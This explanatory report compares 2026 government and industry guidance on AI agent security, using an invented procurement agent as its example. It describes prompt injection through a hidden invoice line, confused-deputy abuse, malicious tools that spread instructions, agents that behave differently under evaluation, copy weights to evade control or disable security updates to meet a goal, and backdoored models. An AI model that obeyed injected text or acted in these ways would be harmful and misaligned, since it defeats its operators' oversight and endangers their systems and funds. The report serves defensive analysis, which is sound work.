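# Recurring principles in AI agent standards: identity, prompt injection resistance, supply chain integrity, human oversight and accountability

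## AI agents and the kinds of guidance written for them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about an invoice, an agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice, compare it with the contract and fill in the payment form. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on such systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies noted that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

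Other governments' offices, standards bodies and industry groups have also published guidance. Five principles recur in it, all of which stem from how agents work. An agent should have its own identity. It should resist prompt injection, in which text the agent reads as data makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Its builders should know where its components come from, people should oversee what it does, and someone should be accountable for it from design to retirement.

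### The agent loop

The language model in an AI agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending a payment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the computer and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin notes that an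 agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control goes back to the user.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual for a toolkit that programmers use to build agents on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first round, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the file and the matching test file. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth response reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop ends. The user typed one line, and nobody specified which commands to run or in what order. By default, the toolkit doesn't limit the number of rounds or the money spent, so a vaguer request ("improve this codebase") can run for a long time.

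Everything accumulates in the context, and a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, and the company warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. It advises programmers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. Such files, and searchable databases of earlier notes, make up an agent's memory, which lets work carry over from one session to the next but can also carry over false or malicious entries.

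An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task. In Anthropic's toolkit, a sub-agent begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response to the agent that started it. This saves room in the main agent's context, but the main agent then works from a summary without receiving the steps behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that human operators may not see those steps either.

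Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that can offer an agent data, prewritten prompts and tools. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes tools as functions for the model to execute. The July 2026 version, in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), keeps the same three offerings. Bolin, whose concern is the computation required, mentions that a server can change its list of tools while the agent is running. The tools available to an agent may therefore differ from those its operator approved.

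### A procurement agent

The six agencies illustrate the risks with an invented organisation that lets an agent handle procurement approvals and letters to vendors. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the name of a trusted agent.

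Suppose a manufacturer runs a more modest version, a procurement agent that reads supplier emails, checks contracts and prepares payments. A finance employee releases the money. The software company that built the agent is the developer. The manufacturer is the operator because it runs the agent and answers for its use. An outside firm provides one minor tool, a currency converter, through an MCP server.

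When nothing goes wrong, an agent might handle a payment like this. A supplier emails an invoice for 400 valves. The harness places the email in the model's context, the model requests the supplier's contract, and the harness fetches it. The contract price matches the invoice, so the model calls the payment tool to draft a transfer to the bank account on file, then writes a short note to the finance employee.

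### Where older security assumptions fail

Security engineers have long relied on separating a program from the data it handles. An ordinary accounts program copies an invoice's text into a field, and a sentence in that field cannot change what the program does next unless the programmer made a mistake. The procurement agent lacks this separation because its model receives the manufacturer's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of text and bases its next step on the whole sequence.

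Harnesses label the parts of a model's input by role. Bolin lists four roles in falling order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant) and explains that a role indicates how much weight the content should have. But weight is a matter of degree, so unless the developer adds a check outside the model, nothing in the loop stops a line in an email from steering the next tool call.

Nobody fixes the agent's actions in advance either. The agencies point out that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions, because of randomness in the model, differences in the context or changes in its surroundings. It may also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. Their example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates to avoid restarts. For the manufacturer, a month of correct payments is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will treat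 the next odd invoice. The operator can still decide beforehand what the agent is able to do at all, which is why so much of the guidance concerns permissions.

Office controls are designed for clerks who work at a human pace and managers who can review the results. The agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, and the logs that might allow a later check are long, repetitive and hard to search for meaningful information. Shared logins make the search harder. If the procurement agent uses the purchasing manager's account, the payment system records both the agent's transfers and the manager's own under the manager's name.

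Staff at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in August 2026 that many of the identity problems around agents have troubled identity management for decades. The six agencies likewise want organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. This seems right for much of the procurement scenario, because excessive access and a single permission review would have exposed the organisation even if a conventional program had held the access. The mixing of instructions and data is harder to fix, because the traditional remedy is to keep the two apart, and a language model reads them together.

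### Basic terms

The guidance borrows most of its vocabulary from ordinary access control. A *credential* proves who an actor is. A password is one, and so is the secret key that one program presents to another. A *token* is a credential, usually short-lived, that grants stated access, such as permission to read the valve supplier's contract for the next ten minutes. (People who build language models also use "token" for the small pieces of text that a model processes. The two senses are unrelated.)

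*Least privilege* means giving an actor only the access that its current task requires. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this principle because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Under least privilege, the procurement agent could read contracts and draft transfers, but not edit a contract or change a supplier's bank details.

*Delegation* means passing some of one's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. The purchasing manager delegates to the procurement agent, which may in turn give a sub-agent a long contract to read. The sub-agent needs access to the contract but not to the payment tool, though a carelessly designed system will give it both.

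A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Bolin explains that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own tool for running commands, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If the manufacturer's agent worked the same way, the outside firm's currency converter would run outside the sandbox that the manufacturer thought contained it.

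### What force the documents have

Rules and advice on AI agents appear in statutes, technical standards, agency guidance, lists of common attacks and vendors' manuals. These documents often use much the same language, but they differ in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Law is binding, and a court or regulator can act on a breach. General law on contracts, privacy and negligence applies to a company that uses an agent as it does to any other. In the United States, however, mandatory federal safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI models were still only bills in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of what Congress might take up. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised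 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

A formal standard comes from a recognised standards body that follows a set procedure for drafting and approval. For example, EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. Companies adopt such standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires them to. When compliance is required, an auditor can check the company against each clause, which is hard to do with looser advice.

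Government guidance is advice that carries a public body's authority but no penalty for ignoring it. The six agencies "recommend" throughout, and they close by disclaiming liability for any loss from relying on their text. NIST wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents, which the three bodies call voluntary in the first sentence.

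Guidance also varies in maturity. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to open a project and invite comments. It drew more than 600 responses. In October four authors, three from NIST and one from the research organisation MITRE, followed with a blog post setting out ten design tenets for agent identity systems. *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that a practice guide with worked examples from the laboratory will come last. In the article, NIST concedes that present standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, so an operator who uses all ten as a checklist today will find gaps that no available product can fill. Guidance can still become binding indirectly. If the manufacturer's largest customer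 writes the joint guidance into a supply contract, its recommendations become obligations for the manufacturer.

Industry risk lists describe how systems fail. The best known come from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes one list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models and another for agents. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. A company can use these resources to check which attacks would work against its own agent, though it cannot comply with them as it would with a standard. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS for this purpose, but caution that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models concentrate on weaknesses of the models, so they may miss some attacks that only agents make possible.

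Company policy covers the rules an operator sets for its staff and the terms and settings a developer builds into a product. A company can change its policy at any time, but a setting can have more immediate effect than any other kind of guidance described here because software enforces it. In its default mode, Anthropic's toolkit sends any tool call that no rule already allows to an approval function written by the programmer, and refuses the call if there is no such function. Another mode runs nearly every permitted tool without asking for approval. Anthropic advises programmers to use that mode only in isolated environments, but they can disregard this advice.

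A document's wording is a poor guide to how binding it is. According to the official site of the Model Context Protocol, users "must" explicitly consent to all data access and operations, but the protocol's maintainers cannot fine anyone. This "must" is a condition for developers who want to follow the protocol properly, whereas a judge may have to rule on a "should" in a contract or regulation.

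### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Some recent American titles use "super intelligence" and "SI" because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write these in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same scope as the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is therefore an AI agent, and the manufacturer's procurement agent would count as one. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human being, but a system doesn't need that level of capability to fall under the order's term.

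MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* confirms that agencies need not revise what they had already published, so both terms are in use, sometimes for the same work. NIST's identity project, for example, had "AI Agent" in its title in February and now has "SI Agent". The order binds only the executive branch. Trump later announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding requirement would probably take a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. The order's own definition stands until an Act of Congress or a later presidential action replaces it.

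## Which principles recur across the guidance

Six documents from 2026 can be compared fairly directly: the joint guidance of the six cyber security agencies, three publications from NIST's work on agent identity, the US practices for incidents in training and evaluation, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI. The joint guidance gives advice on all five principles. Across the six documents, accountability and identity have the widest support and supply chain integrity has the narrowest. Several of the documents share authors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

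### What each document is for

Singapore published its guidance first. Its minister for digital development launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wrote it to extend a general AI framework from 2020. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that it applies to every organisation deploying agents in Singapore, including those that buy agents from someone else. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, for example if a manufacturer's procurement agent sends a payment to the wrong account.

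Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four dimensions. Organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable end users to act responsibly.

NIST began its identity project with its February concept paper, which was open for comment until 2 April. The paper consists largely of questions and sets no requirements. NIST limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation can see and control what they access, and put off the harder problem of outside agents from untrusted sources. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the project has since expanded to consumer uses. In the article, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that most responses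 to the paper came with dozens of pages of attachments, and that standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts this kind of work.

NIST's second publication, a blog post of 27 August, covered bad habits in early deployments, such as people giving an agent their own login. An article in the Japanese trade press, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, summarises its advice. In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October, Booth (2026) set out the ten tenets for organisations that deploy agents and for the standards bodies whose protocols those agents will use. None of this is final, and NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and promises to review feedback on a rolling basis.

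The joint guidance is for a broader readership of governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and concentrates on agents built on language models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divided their advice into four stages. They named developers as the main readers for design, developers and vendors for development, and vendors and operators for deployment and daily operation. The manufacturer would work through the last two stages itself and could use the first two as a list of questions for the software company that built its agent.

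NIST, the NSA and CISA published their incident practices on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is wrong to call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. Singapore had published guidance almost nine months earlier, and the joint guidance, which the NSA and CISA helped write, had been out for five months.

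The incident practices do cover a new subject, which the three bodies call an "SI control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks the operator's limits on its task or the controls that keep people in charge. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident it might be the target. If the procurement agent decided by itself to release a payment that needed the finance employee's approval, that would be a control incident. If it released the payment because of a line hidden in a supplier's invoice, the definition would not cover it, because the attack would be the primary cause.

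### The documents against the five principles

In the table below, "recommended" means the publisher advises readers to take specific action on that principle. "Mentioned" means the subject comes up without such advice, for instance as an open question. A dash means the subject does not come up. Four rows are based on a law firm's or trade publication's account of the document, so a dash in those rows means only that the account does not mention the subject, and the full document may do so. The identity column includes limits on an agent's access, because the documents usually treat identity and permissions together.

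| Document | Identity | Prompt injection | Supply chain | Human oversight | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026, from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Concept paper, February 2026, from NIST | mentioned | mentioned | – | mentioned | mentioned |
| NIST's post of August 2026, following @IT | recommended | – | – | mentioned | recommended |
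| NIST's tenets of October 2026, following Biometric Update | recommended | recommended | – | recommended | recommended |
| Incident practices, October 2026, following National Law Review | recommended | mentioned | mentioned | recommended | recommended |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026, following Baker McKenzie | – | – | – | – | recommended |

No cell is marked "required", because all six documents are voluntary. That label would fit a statute such as the European Union's AI Act, whose duties depend largely on what a system is used for. The dashes in Singapore's row are weak evidence of a gap, since a heading as broad as "technical controls and processes" could cover most of the other columns.

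Supply chain integrity has a weaker case than the other four for being a recurring principle of agent guidance, because only the joint guidance makes a recommendation on it. NIST's identity project covers who may do what, but a converter containing malicious code can still hold a valid credential. The incident practices mention a deliberately backdoored model (one that someone has altered to misbehave on a hidden signal) only because its actions fall outside the definition of a control incident. The principle does have support elsewhere. The six agencies refer readers to work by CISA and the G7 on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

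Documents with identical marks can also give different advice. On prompt injection, the six agencies recommend filters and checks on everything an agent takes in, as well as strict limits on its access. NIST's tenets emphasize those limits. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and describes a design that separates what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A manufacturer that bought a good filter but left the agent's access to the payment system unchanged would be following one part of the joint guidance but missing the main point of the tenets.

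On human oversight, the agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. In its August post, as @IT reports, NIST warned that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by reflex. The two positions are compatible if requests are rare, but an operator who reads only the agencies' guidance could easily design a system that requires approval for every action.

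"Accountability" covers at least two things. Singapore's heading concerns people, while NIST's tenets call for a record of the agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. The joint guidance recommends that organisations define legal accountability in their policies and keep comprehensive logs. The manufacturer would need both the policies and the logs. A perfect log would show that the agent drafted the bad transfer and that the finance employee released it, but not whether the manufacturer or the software company should bear the loss.

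### The joint guidance's five risk categories

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability. These categories don't match the five principles one to one, and the mismatches show what the principles leave out.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or when someone steals its credentials. The agencies' hypothetical procurement agent, which has broad access, is an example. The identity principle is the main safeguard because it covers both least privilege and protection against impersonation.

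Under design and configuration, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that looks up account details. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can keep using those old permissions to reach sensitive account functions. Because the agent is poorly isolated, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Supply chain checks might have caught the component, and a fresh permission check for each request would have stopped much of the damage. Preventing the move to other agents would have required isolation between them, which is not one of the five principles.

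Behaviour risks are the hardest to classify. In the agencies' scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to nearly every file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider is not in the IT group with authority over those logs, but the agent's own permissions allow it to delete them. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Better identity controls would help prevent this.

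The same category also includes the agent that switches off security updates to maximise uptime. Nobody has attacked it, its credentials are genuine and its components may be sound. Identity, resistance to prompt injection and supply chain integrity can do little here except limit what the agent can access. Human oversight or testing might catch the mistake, although the agencies caution that agents may behave differently during evaluation. This seems to me the largest gap in the five principles, because three of them deal mainly with outsiders and impostors, while an agent can also do harm in pursuing the goal its operator gave it.

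Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies imagine a group of agents in which a small flaw makes them repeatedly plan the same work until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious outside tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the group. The malicious tool is a problem of supply chain integrity and prompt injection. The overload and the spreading errors call for ordinary reliability engineering, such as limits on how fast agents can make requests and settings that stop them safely when something fails.

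The accountability category matches its principle most closely. In its example, several agents contribute to approving a payment, the result is wrong, and the logs are too fragmented to show which agent or design choice caused it. The category still overlaps with human oversight, because the agencies also include the limits of human monitoring in it.

### How independent the agreement is

The NSA and CISA co-wrote the joint guidance and the incident practices. Harold Booth, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo worked on the concept paper and the tenets. The tenets' fourth author, Tom Clancy, is from MITRE, whose ATLAS catalogue the joint guidance recommends. Singapore's framework is the only entry in the table without a US agency among its authors, and it has the fewest marks.

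The documents also share sources. The six agencies direct readers to NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request and does not trust a user or program merely for being inside the network. In its concept paper, NIST planned to apply the same guidance. The agencies' recommendation to check an agent's authority for each request and NIST's question about how zero trust should apply to agents are both based on this approach. The incident practices build on two earlier NIST documents, its general cyber security framework and its guide to incident response.

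OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025 before any of the six documents, is the most widely referenced. The six agencies include it in their further reading, along with ETSI's standard for AI models and systems. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, drew on the list in a November webinar when she advised governments to give agents their own time-limited credentials. OWASP, the six agencies and the World Bank therefore might not be three independent sources of support for agent identity.

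Security bodies have good reason to borrow from each other, since inventing separate terms would help nobody. NIST's consultation also gives its tenets a wider base than four authors could. But respondents were answering NIST's questions, which covered identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection, but not where an agent's components come from. The tenets may therefore lack supply chain advice more because of how NIST framed the project than because of what respondents thought important.

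Identity has the best claim to independent support, because Eichholtzer started from law and NIST from network security, and they reached much the same result. Eichholtzer used three concepts that apply to people as much as to software: *representation*, the basis for acting on someone's behalf; a *mandate*, a defined grant of authority; and *delegation*, where permitted. These led her to a record of who granted the authority, who is using it, what it allows and whether the holder may pass it on. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has set up a group to work on the problem with governments. The group's first in-person meeting is due in Paris on 30 November 2026.

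There is much less agreement on the method than on the principle. Galluzzo said that the people NIST heard from were divided, and that more of them favoured adapting existing standards than making a sharper break.

Even fully independent experts could agree on measures that work poorly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit that methods for evaluating agent security are still developing, are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. They say these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The manufacturer has good reason to start with the recurring principles, if only because its customers and auditors are likely to ask about them, but experiments and incident records are needed to measure how much risk each one removes.

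### What recurs outside the five, and what does not

Isolation recurs more clearly than supply chain integrity and would be the best candidate for a sixth principle. The six agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and keeping agents from writing to the logs that record their actions. The incident practices, according to National Law Review, call for single-use computing infrastructure, with network connections limited to an approved list and routed through a monitored gateway. NIST's August post suggested strict sandboxes for agents that run on a user's own computer. Isolation limits the damage from every kind of failure described above, whether the cause is an attacker, a bad component or the agent's own plan.

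Testing and staged deployment have somewhat less support. The agencies want operators to try agents in a sandbox, have specialists attack them, and start with little access, extending or withdrawing it based on the results. The incident practices include drills and a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. The organisation's leaders should be satisfied before the activity begins, which is a single approval rather than the gradual extension of access in the joint guidance. Singapore similarly advises limiting risks beforehand.

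Some demands appear in only one or two places. In the incident practices, the three US bodies tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They specifically name copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a way an agent might keep running undetected. They also define a near miss as an event that almost became a control incident. Singapore's guidance covers end users under a separate heading. In the concept paper, NIST asks who decides whether a person may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. A purchasing clerk at the manufacturer might have access to delivery dates and supplier prices, but a summary of both could reveal a negotiating position that only the directors should know.

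The joint guidance has the most recommendations that appear in none of the other documents. The agencies suggest that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, and that operators score agents for trustworthiness and lower the score after odd behaviour. They also ask developers to keep persuasive language out of tool descriptions, since agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An outside firm could use such a description to get the manufacturer's agent to choose its currency conversion tool.

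The agencies' most unusual suggestion is that, before applying any of these controls, organisations consider alternatives to an agent for repetitive work, including reducing or dropping processes of little value. If the valve supplier sends forty small invoices a month under one contract, the manufacturer could ask for a single monthly bill and have the finance employee check it by hand.

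## Four views on how much autonomy agents should have

Not everyone is as cautious as the agencies, which advise considering whether to drop a process before automating it. Some experts would limit agents to minor tasks until security standards catch up. Others would give an agent more freedom in steps, as evidence grows that it is reliable. NIST wants to adapt the security standards that companies already use so that those companies can adopt agents sooner, and several companies that build agents use technical limits in place of much of human approval. Most people hold more than one of these views.

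### Restricting agents until standards mature

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

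The best argument for this advice is that nobody can yet measure the danger well. The agencies doubt that current tests can validate an agent's security, and they expect excessive permissions, odd behaviour and gaps in accountability to combine in ways that become harder to predict as agents gain authority. A company can still limit the damage from a failure even if it cannot estimate how likely one is. The manufacturer could let its procurement agent compare invoices with contracts and flag differences, since a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time. But it would be hard to describe drafting payments inside the financial system as non-sensitive, even if a finance employee releases the money.

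Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and ask developers not to build the most autonomous agents. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between branches of a program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

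They then considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values. Some potential benefits increased, such as efficiency and help for users, but so did the risks to privacy, safety and security. In their words, "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". Their most specific argument is about security. At the lower four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw. The researchers found "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". They also recalled a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and it took people comparing different warning systems to discover the mistake.

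The argument's weak point is its definition of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define it in the text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels includes any system whose model creates and executes new code. The table's definition would make ordinary coding agents such as Codex, which companies use every day, fully autonomous. Under the narrower definition, a coding agent inside a sandbox is only semi-autonomous, a level the researchers accept, so their ban covers much less. The scale also leaves out what an agent can access. It ranks a coding agent in a sealed sandbox above a payment agent with access to the company's bank account, though the payment agent could do far more harm.

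Companies are not waiting for standards to mature, which is a practical problem for the agencies' milder position. TechInformed, a trade publication, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and 65% reported an agent-related incident in the previous year. Token Security commissioned that survey, so the figures need some caution, and the incidents support the agencies' warning as much as they weaken it. But a restriction does little about agents that the security team doesn't know exist. The agencies also never specify how to tell when standards have matured, so an organisation that follows them has no clear point at which to loosen its restrictions.

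### Widening autonomy in steps

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in stages, which offers a way to go beyond minor tasks. They want people to keep overseeing and understanding an agent as it becomes more independent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), develops this idea in more detail. It reached version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework includes advice on agents' identities, outside tools and human approval, so the law firm's summary used for Singapore's row in the earlier table understates the framework's scope.

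IMDA separates an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*, which Mitchell's scale combines. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. An organisation can therefore increase one without changing the other. For example, the manufacturer could let its agent investigate a disputed invoice in whatever order it chooses, but give it read-only access.

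IMDA asks organisations to decide how much freedom a task allows by estimating how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Sensitive data, permission to change records and irreversible actions raise the severity. Complex tasks, freedom to choose the method and contact with outside systems raise the likelihood.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored every kind of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos counts the actions in the first group as fully reversible, which seems generous. If an impostor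 obtains a new password, an engineer can reset it again but can't undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has been expanding in stages both who can use coding agents and which tools the agents can use. In October 2025 it gave two coding agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without any MCP servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. It is now starting to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, and outside contractors will follow. It is also adding approved MCP servers a few at a time.

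Both documents leave the operator to decide what evidence justifies giving an agent more autonomy, but their recommendations together make a reasonable test. IMDA wants organisations to test repeatedly on varied data and to examine the whole workflow, including whether the agent asks for approval when it should. The agencies also recommend deliberate attacks and tests at several levels of autonomy. With enough results from daily use, the operator can then see whether the agent performs as well on real work. If the procurement agent made a serious error in 1% of payments, it would still have about a 5% chance of drafting 300 in a row without one. That calculation assumes the payments are alike and nobody is attacking the system, so a clean record is even weaker evidence when an agent starts reading email from strangers.

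Reducing an agent's autonomy requires less evidence than expanding it. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and IMDA suggests alerts for attempts at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. IMDA also suggests that a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full governance review, because a small change to a complex system can have large effects. If the software company replaces the model in the procurement agent, the manufacturer can't rely only on its experience with the old one.

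The most convenient measure for this approach is ambiguous. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions. A low rate might mean that the agent is reliable, but IMDA warns that it might also mean that reviewers are approving requests without thinking. The same rate could therefore justify either more autonomy or an investigation. Neither IMDA nor the agencies set a numerical threshold, so a manager who wants to save money can usually find grounds to give the agent more autonomy.

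### Adapting existing security standards

NIST is partly concerned that organisations will adopt agents too slowly. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The centre wants people to adopt agents widely and with confidence, and agents to act securely for their users and work with each other's systems. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that without confidence and common ways to connect, innovators may face "stunted adoption".

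The initiative has three parts. NIST will help industry develop standards and promote American leadership in international standards bodies, support community-maintained open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. It also planned meetings, starting in April, on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. NIST is explicit about its commercial and national aims, and hopes to cement US dominance in the technology.

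The identity project applies this thinking to agent identity. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need the same identity foundation that people and other software already rely on. Biometric Update says the project promises organisations a clear way to put agents into production using identity and authorisation standards they already know. NIST will also share what it learns from real deployments with the standards bodies.

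This appeals to the manufacturer because it already has a login system, access rules and auditors who understand both. If the agent uses the same system and rules, the security team can see what it is allowed to do and revoke its access in the usual way. Part of the work is already under way, and IMDA points to the Model Context Protocol, which uses OAuth 2.1, an established standard for giving a program limited access without handing over a password.

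Industry also supports the approach. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards and to match rules to risk and context. The council also warned of "jagged intelligence", meaning that highly capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks. Access standards don't prevent such failures, so an agent with the right permissions can still misread a contract.

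Existing standards also fit agents less well than this approach assumes. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* argues that agents raise problems of security, identity and governance that existing frameworks weren't built to handle. IMDA says that authorisation systems typically grant fixed permissions in advance, whereas an agent may need different permissions as its task changes. It also says that authentication systems are usually designed for a single individual, but one agent may act for several people with different rights, or start sub-agents. A company that moves quickly must work around these limits itself.

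Mondaq also claims that the initiative turns agent risk into a compliance obligation, which is hard to accept because Mondaq expects NIST to coordinate rather than mandate.

### Replacing approvals with technical limits

Human approval is slow, and people get worse at it as requests pile up. IMDA still wants people to approve important actions, but acknowledges that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes "impractical at scale". Some companies conclude that software should block forbidden actions and that people should be asked only occasionally. They explain their methods in IMDA's case studies, where they naturally present their own products favourably.

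Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can access, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. It also holds the salary figures and bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes. Terminal 3 argues that the risk of someone tricking the agent into leaking personal data is "eliminated by design", because the agent never has the data.

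The director's authority therefore covers a whole month's work, and no one has to check each step. This is a strong argument for the narrow problem of leaking data. A convincing but false email can change what a language model tries to do, but it can't add an employee's bank details to a context that doesn't contain them.

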